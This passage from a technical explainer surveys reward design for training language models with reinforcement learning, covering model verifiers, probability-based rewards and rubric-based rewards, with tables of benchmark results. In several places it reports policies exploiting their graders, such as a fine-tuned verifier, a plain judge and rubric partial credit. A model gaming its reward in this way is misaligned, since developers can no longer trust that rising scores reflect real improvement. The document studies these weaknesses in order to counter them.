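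Both verifiers beat the rule in every case, and the small one did about as well as its teacher. The soft reward helped with two of the algorithms but not with REINFORCE++, and in mathematics it made almost no difference. The soft reward also needs care under GRPO, because scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.98 for four right answers would become advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1.

Su and colleagues also tried a soft reward that needs no model, based on the share of words the answer and the reference have in common. Training on it with REINFORCE lowered accuracy in mathematics from the untrained policy's 43.4% to 41.7%, while the strict rule raised it to 57.2%. Extra words in a right answer reduce the overlap, so a looser string comparison can't replace a comparison of meanings.

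The trained verifier's advantage grew with more data. As training examples increased from 20,000 to 100,000, multi-subject accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the verifier but fell to 16.9% with the rule. Qwen2.5-72B graded the tests and was also used to train the small verifier, so the policy may partly have learned what this grader accepts, but that seems unlikely to account for an 18-point gap.

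### Consulting a model only after a rule rejects

Since rules rarely accept a wrong answer, developers can save computation by sending only the rejected answers to a model. Huang and colleagues combined a rule-based checker with a small reasoning model that had not been trained as a verifier. On the dataset they used for training, the combination accepted 96.8% of correct answers, compared with 93.5% for the rules alone. The share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 99.5% to 98.6%. The model alone accepted only 77.4% of correct answers because it tended to overthink easy comparisons.

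A policy trained with the rule and the model combined averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the rule alone, and training took 25.7% longer. The model can only turn the rule's rejections into acceptances, so the combination keeps the rule's few false positives and adds the model's own.

Xu and colleagues' TinyV works the same way but uses a model trained for the task. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 159,000 examples, half of them right answers and half wrong. Some were real rejections from their audit, and others were variants that a larger model wrote to resemble them. TinyV outputs "True" or "False" without reasoning first, because a version that did so was too slow for training. TinyV lengthened each training step by only 6%.

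Training with TinyV raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on four mathematics benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's from 57.2% to 60.0%. Much of the improvement came from HardVerify-Math, 250 questions that Xu and colleagues selected because their answers are hard to verify. Without it, the gains shrink to 0.2 and 1.6 points. The training data also favoured TinyV, because the rule-based checker had rejected right answers to each of the 5,000 training questions. However, the same checker graded the other three benchmarks, so it may have hidden some progress by rejecting right answers there too. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has reported how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

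General-Reasoner, a 2025 project that trained models on questions from many subjects, produced another 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Huang and colleagues tested it on mathematics answers that a rule had rejected, and it accepted 86% of the correct ones. When they trained a model on general-science questions with this verifier as a second stage after the rule, accuracy on the GPQA Diamond test reached 45.0%, compared with 41.4% with the rule alone. The rule accepted only 47% of the correct answers in the general-science collection, so it left a much larger share for the verifier to recover than in mathematics.

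#### Why a more accurate verifier may add little

General-Reasoner's verifier was far more accurate than the untrained model that Huang and colleagues had used first, which recognized only about half of the right answers that the rule had rejected. When used as rewards in mathematics, however, the two produced policies with nearly equal scores, 57.0% with General-Reasoner's verifier and 57.3% with the untrained model. Gupta and Joshi report a similar result for xVerify, a family of models built to check answers. xVerify is much more accurate than the rule-based checker Math-Verify on fixed sets of answers, but as a reward it improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points.

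One likely reason is that there is little left to gain. The rule-based verifier in Huang and colleagues' experiment missed 6.5% of correct answers, and catching them affects training only when it changes how the answers to one prompt compare with each other. Another is that a policy can adapt to a strict verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite policies that learned to put their final answers in a box because Math-Verify checked for a box, which leaves fewer errors for a more flexible verifier to correct. Testing on a fixed set of answers also can't show whether a verifier will stay accurate when a policy trains against it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a verifier that was more accurate than its starting model, but the policy learned to exploit it and scored only 55.6%.

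The practical value of a model verifier therefore depends mostly on how poorly rule-based scoring works. It is small for mathematics with short answers and larger for other subjects.

### Grading in parts or by a protocol

The methods so far give one verdict on the whole answer, which suits a question with one result. *StructVRM* (2025), from ByteDance, reports that 37% of the exam questions its team analyzed were hard or impossible for rules to verify. Many had several parts or blanks. With a single verdict, a policy that solves three parts out of four gets the same reward as one that solves none.

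The StructVRM verifier gives each part a list of scores, one for each blank, and each score is 1 or 0. If s_j is the list for part j and there are k parts, the reward is

R = (1/k) Σ mean(s_j)

Suppose a question has four parts, and the first part has two blanks. If the policy fills one of the blanks correctly and gets two of the other three parts right, the reward is (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.625. The benefit of partial credit is clearest when no answer in a group is completely right. For example, if four answers solve three, two, one and none of four equal parts, a single verdict on each whole answer would score them all 0 and produce no update under GRPO. Partial scores of 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 would give advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

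To train the verifier, the team collected over 200,000 examples in which a larger model had graded each part. Under the grading instructions, an answer is right if it means the same as the reference or is mathematically equivalent to it, regardless of the steps. The verifier agreed with human experts on 96.83% of a separate test set. Averaging across parts gives an easy first part as much weight as a difficult last one, so a policy can earn a good deal of reward without solving the part that matters most.

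A judge can also follow a fixed procedure, such as the one in *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) for questions about images and documents. The judge identifies the type of answer, extracts the final answer, applies the scoring rule for that type, and gives a verdict. For answers in words, it expands the answer and the reference into full sentences and compares their meaning. The judge uses the same instructions for nearly all questions.

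Wang and colleagues tested this on 273 pairs of answers that they had chosen to be difficult, and ran each comparison five times:

| Verifier | Accuracy | Same verdict in all comparisons of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 67.0% | 100.0% |
| Judge with a plain question | 79.1% | 78.6% |
| Judge with the procedure | 91.9% | 92.3% |

The effect on training was again smaller than the effect on accuracy. Policies trained with the procedure did better than those trained with the plain judge on eight of nine benchmarks, and averaged 1.8 points higher across all nine. Inconsistency may not be the only reason for this gap, since Wang and colleagues also saw the policy exploit the plain judge.

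### Using the policy's own probability of the reference

If a trusted answer is available, training may not need a verifier. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposed VeriFree, in which the policy writes only its reasoning. The software then appends the reference answer and uses the probability the policy assigns to it as the reward. Reasoning that leads towards the right answer should make the reference answer more probable.

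#### Why this equals an exact match

The method is closely related to ordinary RLVR. Given a question x, the policy writes reasoning z and then an answer y. An exact-match reward is 1 if y is identical to the reference y\* and 0 otherwise. Its average over all the answers that the policy might write after the same reasoning is

E[reward | x, z] = Σ_y π(y | x, z) · 1[y = y\*] = π(y\* | x, z)

Here π(y | x, z) is the probability that the policy writes y after x and z, and 1[y = y\*] is 1 when the two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. Every term in the sum is zero except the one for y\*, so the sum equals the probability of the reference answer. Since this holds for any reasoning, it also holds on average over the reasoning the policy might write, so the two rewards define the same objective.

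Suppose that after some piece of reasoning the policy writes the right answer, "6", 70% of the time. An exact-match reward is 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't, while VeriFree's reward is always 0.7. The average is the same, but VeriFree removes the randomness of sampling an answer. Zhou and colleagues prove that its updates vary no more than those of exact match, and usually less.

Each update has two parts. The first makes the reasoning more probable if its reward is above the average of the other attempts, and less probable if it is below. The second trains the policy to write the reference answer after that reasoning, weighted by the reward. Some earlier methods weighted every attempt equally here. Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning that concludes there are 7 apples when the answer is 6. With equal weights, training would push the policy to write "6" after that reasoning.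 VeriFree gives such an attempt little weight, because "6" is improbable after it.

On MMLU-Pro, training with VeriFree raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 33.3% to 46.9%. Training with a model verifier raised it to 47.0%, but that required keeping a second model in memory.

#### Paraphrases and long answers

The proof assumes that only one string is correct. Suppose the reference is 8/5, and after sound reasoning the policy writes "1.6" with probability 0.9 and "8/5" with probability 0.05. A verifier that treats 1.6 and 8/5 as equal would give an average reward of 0.95, while VeriFree gives 0.05. Gupta and Joshi observe that VeriFree in effect has the same false negatives as exact matching.

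This is less damaging than it looks because training compares attempts at the same question. If unsound reasoning gives "8/5" a probability of 0.001, the sound attempt still scores higher. But VeriFree, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation, so a small difference in probability produces a small update. Zhou and colleagues found that one reference per question was enough to improve reasoning, and that adding equivalent answers helped only slightly. Their questions had short answers, which can be worded in fewer ways.

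Length is a more serious problem because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of six tokens has a probability of 0.53, but one of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.005. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that VeriFree was used only with references shorter than seven tokens. The school mathematics answers that Su and colleagues collected are much longer on average.

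#### RLPR's average over tokens

RLPR replaces the product with the mean of the token probabilities. Yu and colleagues compare two sets of probabilities for a three-token reference, (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) and (0.05, 0.7, 0.9). The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, so a small change in one token's probability makes the product five times as large. The means are 0.537 and 0.550. A synonym that makes one word of the reference improbable therefore lowers the reward much less with the mean than with the product.

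The mean gives up the equality with an exact match, and it can be high for the wrong reasons. Once the first words of a reference are in place, the next ones are often easy to predict whatever the reasoning was. RLPR corrects for this by calculating the same mean, r′, without any reasoning and subtracting it:

r̂ = clip(r − r′, 0, 1)

The clip function sets negative values to 0. If r′ is 0.40 and four attempts have means of 0.70, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.30, their rewards are 0.30, 0.05, 0 and 0. Under GRPO, subtracting the same number from every attempt's mean changes nothing, so only the clipping has an effect. Clipping stops training from distinguishing between attempts whose reasoning made the reference less probable than it was without reasoning.

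RLPR filters out prompts that offer nothing to learn. Fractional rewards rarely tie, so it drops prompts whose rewards have a low standard deviation and adjusts the threshold as training proceeds. This also keeps GRPO from magnifying trivial differences in reward.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions and compared it with other versions of the same model:

| Reward | Four general benchmarks | All seven benchmarks |
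|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| VeriFree | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| Rule | 54.7 | 52.6 |
| General-Reasoner's verifier | 54.8 | 52.0 |
| RLPR | 56.1 | 53.6 |

RLPR scored highest, but it beat the rule by only 1.0 point across all seven benchmarks. The lead was 3.8 points with Llama3.1-8B and 0.7 with the small Gemma2-2B. Yu and colleagues reproduced VeriFree themselves for the comparison, because Zhou and colleagues had released results only for newer Qwen models.

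There is stronger evidence that the mean follows correctness. Gupta and Joshi report how well RLPR's reward agreed with human labels on general questions, using ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. RLPR's reward reached about 0.90, compared with 0.61 for a rule and 0.69 for a model verifier. A rule that never accepted a wrong answer would score 0.61 if it recognized just 22% of right ones, so these questions must have been very hard for rules. ROC-AUC somewhat favours graded scores, since a yes-or-no verifier produces many ties. It also compares answers to different questions, while GRPO only compares answers to the same question.

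RLPR ranked answers much better than the rule but led it by only a little, which is consistent with the results for xVerify. The small lead may be partly because RLPR scores only the reasoning. The policy writes a final answer, but the software replaces it with the reference before calculating the reward. The update then reinforces the original answer along with the reasoning, even if the reasoning was good and the answer was carelessly wrong.

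Averaging reduces the problem of paraphrases but does not remove it. Gupta and Joshi cite later work in which probability rewards still gave correct paraphrases too little credit. Long answers also remain difficult, because the decisive word may be one token among many. If the reasoning raises the probability of a date from 0.01 to 0.95 in a 50-token reference, the mean rises by only 0.019, which ordinary variation in the other 49 tokens could easily hide. Yu and colleagues' benchmarks consist mostly of short-answer questions, so their results provide little evidence about long answers.

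#### Likelihood rewards with credit for each token

*GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) uses the logarithm of the reference's probability, which is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities. If a reference has 50 tokens, its probability is about 0.005 when each token has probability 0.9, and about 0.00001 when each has probability 0.8. Both are close to zero, but their logarithms, −5.3 and −11.2, are easy to tell apart. However, a single improbable token can dominate the sum, as it can the product, so a synonym may again lower the score sharply.

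GeneralThinker's main change concerns which parts of the reasoning get the credit. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. GeneralThinker compares how probable each reasoning token is when the prompt contains the reference answer with how probable an earlier copy of the policy finds it without that answer. Tokens that fit better with the answer get more credit:

A_t = A + λ|A|ω_t

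A is the advantage of the whole attempt, ω_t measures how well token t fits on a scale from −1 to 1, and λ is 0.1. If an attempt has an advantage of +1.5, each token's advantage is between 1.35 and 1.65. Because the adjustment is at most 10%, a token's advantage always has the same sign as the attempt's.

Piao and Park trained the same Qwen2.5 model with three rewards on about 21,000 questions:

| Reward | Mathematics and science | General |
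|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 31.48 | 34.56 |
| Logarithm of the probability | 31.49 | 36.37 |
| Logarithm with credit for each token | 33.97 | 37.04 |

The logarithm alone helped on general questions but not in mathematics and science. Assigning credit to each token added 2.48 points in those subjects, but more than half of that gain came from solving four more of the 40 problems in AMC23. Token-level credit also depended on the limits built into the formula. Without them, the general score fell to 34.31. Piao and Park acknowledge that a token may fit the reference answer merely because it hints at the answer or shares its format, without having contributed to the solution.

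Every benchmark was graded by exact match, and the general ones are multiple-choice tests. The results are therefore evidence that likelihood is a more informative reward on questions that a program could already check, but they don't show how well likelihood handles paraphrases and long answers.

### When the reference is wrong

Both approaches need a correct reference, however good the comparison. If the reference is wrong, a verifier would reject a correct answer that contradicts it, and a probability reward would favour reasoning that leads to the mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite findings that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used programming test, are wrong, and that 62% of a sample of database questions had labelling errors. In the work they survey, the only remedy for wrong references was to check the labels again.

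## Scoring answers against a rubric

Someone can use a reference answer to list what any good answer should contain, and a judge can then check new answers against the list. An answer can differ from the reference in wording, order and length and still get full marks. Teachers have long graded essays this way. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), Chen, Han and colleagues trace the rubric to educational measurement and sort rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall judgement, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions, and an atomic rubric consists only of yes-or-no questions.

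*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) makes the best-known case for training on rubrics. It argues that a judge can grade quality once it is broken into explicit criteria. A judge may have no firm basis for giving medical advice 6 out of 10 instead of 7, but it can usually tell whether the advice names the right dose. The paper presents rubrics as a middle ground between right-or-wrong checks, which suit few tasks, and reward models trained on preferences, which often reward superficial features such as length. Ordinary RLVR is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check.

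### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers. For each question, a language model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) used the reference answer to write an average of 7.5 criteria. It labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid). Each criterion had to make sense by itself, so that a judge could apply it without specialist knowledge.

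One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150, because correcting the imbalance too fast is dangerous. The essential criteria are applying the formula correctly and recommending about 150. An important criterion is explaining why the patient should get only part of the calculated amount at first. A program could check the number 150 but not the explanation.

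In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and a program adds up the weights:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose someone asks how to treat a minor burn. The rubric gives 5 points for advising cool running water, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor, and 2 for suggesting a loose dressing. A penalty criterion, also worth 2, concerns home remedies such as butter. Gunjal and colleagues word pitfalls positively, so an answer earns these 2 points by not recommending butter. Four answers might score as follows:

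| Answer | Water (5) | Doctor (3) | Dressing (2) | No butter (2) | Reward | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | 12/12 = 1.00 | +1.57 |
| B | yes | yes | no | no | 8/12 = 0.67 | 0 |
| C | yes | no | no | yes | 7/12 = 0.58 | −0.39 |
| D | no | yes | no | yes | 5/12 = 0.42 | −1.18 |

A developer could instead subtract 2 points from any answer that recommends butter and divide by the 10 points available for the other criteria. The rewards would be 1.0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, but the advantages would be the same, because GRPO only uses the relative distances between rewards.

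The size of the penalty matters more. Answer B recommends butter and still ranks above answer C, which is incomplete but safe. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for questions about images, avoids this by treating pitfalls as vetoes, so an answer that falls into one loses the credit it earned elsewhere. With a veto, B's reward would be 0 and its advantage −1.24, the lowest of the four.

In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric with its labels and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. The judge can then treat the butter as a serious mistake without anyone choosing a number for it. Implicit aggregation also takes less work. For 16 answers to a prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria, it needs 16 marks, while explicit aggregation needs 120 verdicts. However, nobody can see which criterion lowered an answer's mark.

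### What *Rubrics as Rewards* found

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared rubrics with direct ratings, in which the same judge marks each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. They tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and the science models on GPQA Diamond. According to the conference version of *Rubrics as Rewards* (2026), the best rubric method beat direct ratings by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA Diamond in relative terms. A rise from 20 to 26 points, for example, would count as 30%.

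The HealthBench result may overstate the method's benefit. GPT-4o-mini graded answers in both training and testing, and HealthBench scores answers by rubric, as the training did. The gain was much smaller on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test to which neither concern applies.

Implicit aggregation did best overall, with a small but consistent lead over a judge that was given the reference answer when rating. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to generic criteria missing what a particular question requires.

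The weights mattered little. In a separate experiment on HealthBench, policies trained with full rubrics scored 37.2%. Removing the pitfalls did not change the score, and removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Using a wider range of criteria therefore seems to have helped more than weighting them carefully. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls had no effect because language models have trouble predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

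They also claim that rubrics make the result depend less on the judge's size. When they trained policies with judges of different sizes, scores ranged from 0.250 to 0.279 with rubrics and from 0.220 to 0.254 with direct ratings. Rubrics narrowed the spread only slightly, from 0.034 to 0.029. Stronger evidence for rubrics is that the lowest score with them nearly matched the highest without them. The smallest judge gained the most from rubrics, presumably because they supplied knowledge it lacked.

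### Where the criteria come from

If a rubric's value lies in the knowledge it gives the judge, it should matter what its writer knew. Gunjal and colleagues tested this by training on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating with the reference answer | 31.7% |
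| Rubric written by a model without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with the reference | 35.9% |

Using either a reference or a rubric alone added about 8 points over direct rating, and using both added 12. The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from references, so the writer's knowledge seems to matter more than whether the writer is human.

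Using a stronger model to write the rubrics only partly made up for the lack of references. Without references, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, compared with 32.4% for o3-mini's and 31.9% for those of Qwen-7B, a small open model. With references, o3-mini's rubrics led to a score of 35.9%.

Rubric criteria can come from long documents instead of reference answers. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* draws its criteria from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents and gives the judge supporting material that the policy does not see. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way also improved on four mathematics and science benchmarks unrelated to the documents.

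When a question has a definite answer, a rubric has the same drawback as StructVRM's partial credit: a policy may collect points and still get the answer wrong. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had OpenAI's o3 write rubrics for 545,000 open-ended science questions, with 14.5 criteria each on average. They then added the final answer as one more criterion:

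R = (w_ans j_ans + Σ w_i j_i) / (w_ans + Σ w_i)

Here j_ans is 1 if the final answer matches the reference, w_ans is its weight, and j_i and w_i are the verdicts and weights for the rubric items. Because the formula is still a sum, a wrong answer can get some reward. But if w_ans is larger than all the other weights combined, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and the rubric only affects the ranking within each group.

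If writing good criteria requires a trusted reference answer, rubrics extend training to few tasks that reference-based scoring doesn't already cover. Three methods from 2026 replace the reference with other sources of knowledge: answers from stronger models, people's preferences, and the policy's own ability to compare answers.

### QUBRIC: rewriting the question along with the rubric

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QUBRIC*, argue that vague questions lead to vague rubrics. A question like "explain machine learning" has too many good answers to list, so a rubric writer falls back on criteria such as "the explanation is accurate", which leave the judge to decide what is accurate. They contrast these with criteria that contain the knowledge needed for grading, such as one requiring the answer to explain that water expands when freezing because of hydrogen bonding. The judge then only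 has to check whether the answer includes that explanation.

Simply asking a model to make a question more specific can make the rubric too strict to distinguish between answers. One user asked what testosterone level is safe in men. A model narrowed this to the upper limit for men aged 20 to 50 in a particular 2018 guideline, and the rubric then required an exact figure and a citation. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so GRPO had no score differences to learn from.

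QUBRIC, a method from a team mostly at Amazon, starts from what a good answer should contain. Four strong models answer the original question, and the software extracts key points from their answers. A model then writes a realistic scenario whose right answer centers on one or two of those points. The testosterone question became a case about a sports doctor who finds a level of 1,450 ng/dL in an Olympic powerlifter. One criterion in the new rubric was whether the answer suggests ruling out natural causes. Ten of the 13 criteria distinguished between the four sampled answers.

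A model writes the criteria by comparing a strong model's answer with the policy's and looking for content the policy left out. A filter then keeps only questions that the untrained policy passes 20% to 50% of the time. During training, the question's own rubric makes up 70% of the reward, and general criteria on safety, factual accuracy and formatting make up the other 30%.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 rewritten questions and tested it on the hard prompts of ArenaHard:

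| Training | ArenaHard, hard prompts |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.0 |
| Rubrics for the original questions | 68.6 |
| Rewording only | 67.1 |
| Scenarios without key points | 73.6 |
| QUBRIC without the filter | 69.7 |
| QUBRIC without comparing answers | 71.1 |
| QUBRIC | 76.5 |

Rubric training on the original questions left the model worse than before, which is good evidence that a rubric alone is not enough. In the table, leaving out the key points lowered the score by 2.9 points, while writing the rubric without the policy's answer lowered it by 5.4 and dropping the filter by 6.8, which suggests that the key points were not the most important part. Much of QUBRIC's advantage may therefore come from choosing questions and criteria on which the policy's answers differ.

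The training also improved results on subjects it had not covered. The average score on three benchmarks of moral, legal and narrative reasoning rose from 56.4 to 62.7, compared with 58.1 when rubrics were used with the original questions. One of the three benchmarks is graded by exact match, and its score rose from 64.5 to 68.8, so a lenient judge cannot explain the whole improvement. These results come from single runs. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows strict formatting instructions, the score fell from 84.0 to 82.3.

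### Rubric-ARM: training the rubric writer and the judge

Rubric-ARM learns to write rubrics from data on which of two responses people or models prefer, which is much more plentiful than data on what a correct response contains. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Xu, Liu and colleagues train two 8-billion-parameter models. One reads a prompt and writes a rubric. The other, the judge, reads the prompt, the rubric and two responses, and picks the better response. The reward is 1 if the judge's choice matches the recorded preference and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to label the rubrics, because a rubric counts as good if it leads the judge to the recorded preference.

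One prompt, for example, contains a description of the suffering caused by war, followed by a question about whether a thumb war is violent. An earlier judge model chose a long response about armed conflict. Rubric-ARM's first criterion required the response to address thumb wars directly, and its judge chose the response that did.

The rubric writer and the judge first learn by imitating example rubrics and judgements. Reinforcement learning then alternates between them, training first the judge with the rubrics fixed and then the writer with the judge fixed. If both changed at once, neither would have a stable target. For example, the writer might produce a better rubric but get no reward because the judge had not yet learned to use it.

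Xu, Liu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for training the judge first. If the judge makes the right choice with probability p, the randomness of its verdicts adds noise proportional to p(1 − p) to each update. The rubric writer's updates contain this noise and also vary from one sampled rubric to the next. The proof that the rubric writer's updates are noisier overall depends on an assumption about the relative size of the two models' updates.

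The results come from ten scores on tests of how often a judge prefers the better response:

| Judge | Average |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, writing and applying rubrics | 58.9 |
| Both models trained separately by imitation | 70.1 |
| Rubric-ARM with the writer trained first | 72.4 |
| Rubric-ARM | 74.8 |
| Rubric-ARM, majority vote of five judgements | 76.2 |

The model trained separately by imitation comes from *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), whose collection of prompts and rubrics also supplied Rubric-ARM's training data. Imitation accounts for most of the improvement over the untrained model, and reinforcement learning adds another 4.7 points. The evidence about training order is weaker than the averages suggest, because one score accounts for 1.75 of the 2.4 points. That score, for following precise instructions, was 41.9 with the judge trained first and 24.4 with the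 writer trained first.

Xu, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using Rubric-ARM as the reward, and the model's average on tests of instruction following and user preference rose from 46.8 to 55.4. When the reward was instead RM-R1, a judge that reasons at length before choosing, the average reached 52.3. On a creative writing benchmark, a policy trained on Rubric-ARM's preferences scored 39.3, only slightly more than the 38.8 reported for *Rubrics as Rewards*.

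Preferences are easier to collect than reference answers, but any bias in them carries over into training, as it does with Baidu's multiple-choice questions. A rubric would also make the bias look like a reasoned standard.

### Rubric Curriculum RL: grading is easier than writing

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, use no reference answers, preference data or stronger model during training. They rely on the idea that it is easier to recognize a good story than to write one, even for the same model. To test this, they had a model write N stories for a prompt, compare them all in pairs, and pick the one that won most often. The gap between grading and writing is

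V(N) − G

where G is the average quality of a single story and V(N) is the average quality of the story the model picks. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, judged the quality. The picked stories were better than single ones even with N = 2. The gap grew with N, and it was larger for an 8-billion-parameter model than for one with 4 billion.

During training, a frozen copy of the original model acts as the judge. It compares the policy's answers in pairs on one criterion at a time, and an answer's reward for that criterion is the share of the other answers it beats. With eight answers, an answer that beats five of the other seven gets 5/7, or about 0.71.

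Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. With four criteria, the newest has a weight of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. When Motwani and colleagues trained on a single criterion, overall story quality peaked at about 100 steps and then fell, though the score on the criterion kept rising. They chose the 100-step interval for this reason.

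Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred those of the trained Qwen3-4B to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares stories, the results were:

| Training | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% |
| Criteria added gradually, absolute scores | 55.7% |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% |
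| Criteria added gradually, comparisons | 73.9% |

For stories, then, most of the gain came from comparing answers, and gradually adding criteria contributed only a little by this measure. Adding them gradually may matter more in long runs. The policy trained on a fixed rubric with absolute scores stopped improving within a few hundred steps, but the full method kept improving past 1,000.

The order of the criteria was not crucial on FictionBench, where three random orders gave win rates of 73.9% to 81.0%. But on another writing benchmark, the same orders gave win rates of 51.4% to 72.1%.

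The pattern was reversed on HealthBench. The full method improved the score by 14.6%, gradual criteria with absolute scores by 13.4%, and a fixed rubric by only 8.3%. Motwani and colleagues explain that health criteria are easier to check, so a judge can score them reliably without comparing answers.

The full method used only 13 general health criteria but did slightly better than training on HealthBench's separate rubrics for each prompt, which gave 13.5%. This seems to contradict Gunjal and colleagues' finding that generic rubrics do worse, but Motwani and colleagues built the 13 criteria from HealthBench's own evaluation rubrics, so the criteria were probably much better suited to the test than a list someone might write for a new field.

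Grading is also not always easier for a model than writing. One of the health criteria is that the answer lists all the side effects of a suggested treatment. A model that doesn't know a side effect can't notice that it is missing, however many answers it compares. The method is therefore better suited to qualities that a reader can recognize from the text alone, such as a coherent plot, than to facts that the model never learned.

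Comparisons also take a lot of compute. Eight answers make 28 pairs, so each prompt needs 364 comparisons once all 13 criteria are in use. To reduce this number, Motwani and colleagues suggest a tournament in which each answer is compared with only some of the others.

### Costly experts and stale criteria

Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, and few fields could afford to produce as many for training. A cheaper option is to ask experts for a small number of judgements and turn them into one rubric for the whole task. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this approach at the investment company Vanguard, with a model that rewrites users' questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 of these queries and explained their grades. The team condensed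 the explanations into four criteria: whether the query keeps the user's intent, includes the important names and numbers, is specific, and is well formed. Before training, the team checked that a judge using these criteria ranked queries as the experts had.

They combined the rubric with a score for how highly the search ranked passages containing the answer. With a simple right-or-wrong reward for finding the answer, only 6.5% of groups had any difference in reward for GRPO to learn from. With the combined reward, the share was about 44%. Most of that increase came from the search score, which reached 41.4% on its own. But training on the search score alone did not improve the searches, which found the answer in the top three results for 71.9% of questions, the same as with the users' original wording. Adding the rubric raised this to 74.0%.

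This suggests that 100 expert judgements can be enough to guide training usefully. But the test was easy because it used public general-knowledge questions with known answers. A program could therefore compute the search score, which made up 85% of the reward in the run that reached 74.0%. Financial advice, where experts are most needed, may have no known answers for computing such a score.

Rubrics can also become less useful as the policy improves. Suppose that all four answers about the burn now recommend water, mention the doctor and avoid butter, but only two suggest a dressing. Those two get a reward of 1.00 and the others get 0.83. GRPO converts these rewards to advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if two answers were right and two were wrong. The criteria that every answer meets cancel out, so the dressing, which is the least important criterion, determines the whole update.

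Several groups have responded by revising the rubric during training. *RARE* (2026) describes some methods that periodically revise one rubric for the whole task based on the policy's recent answers, and others that update the criteria for each prompt based on how the answers to that prompt differ. A method called RLER keeps the initial requirements and adds new criteria, which reduces the risk that the policy forgets what it learned first. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), the model that writes the rubric is trained along with the policy, and the software divides updates between the two according to how informative the rewards are.

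Changing the rubric during training does not interfere with GRPO, which only compares answers scored at the same time. But it makes progress harder to track, because a reward of 0.7 late in training may reflect stricter criteria than 0.7 did at the start. Developers need a separate, fixed test to know whether the policy is improving. *EvoRS* (2026) adds that methods that revise the rubric usually update only the criteria and leave the scoring and weighting unchanged, so a badly chosen penalty would remain after every revision.

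*RubricArmor* (2026) points out that revising a rubric during training can only respond to behaviour the policy has already shown. It instead simulates how a policy might exploit the rubric and repairs the rubric before training starts. Deriving criteria by comparing a policy's answers with each other has a similar limit. If every answer omits the same warning, the comparison cannot produce a criterion for it unless it also includes an answer from a better-informed source.

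## Scoring whole answers with reward models and comparisons

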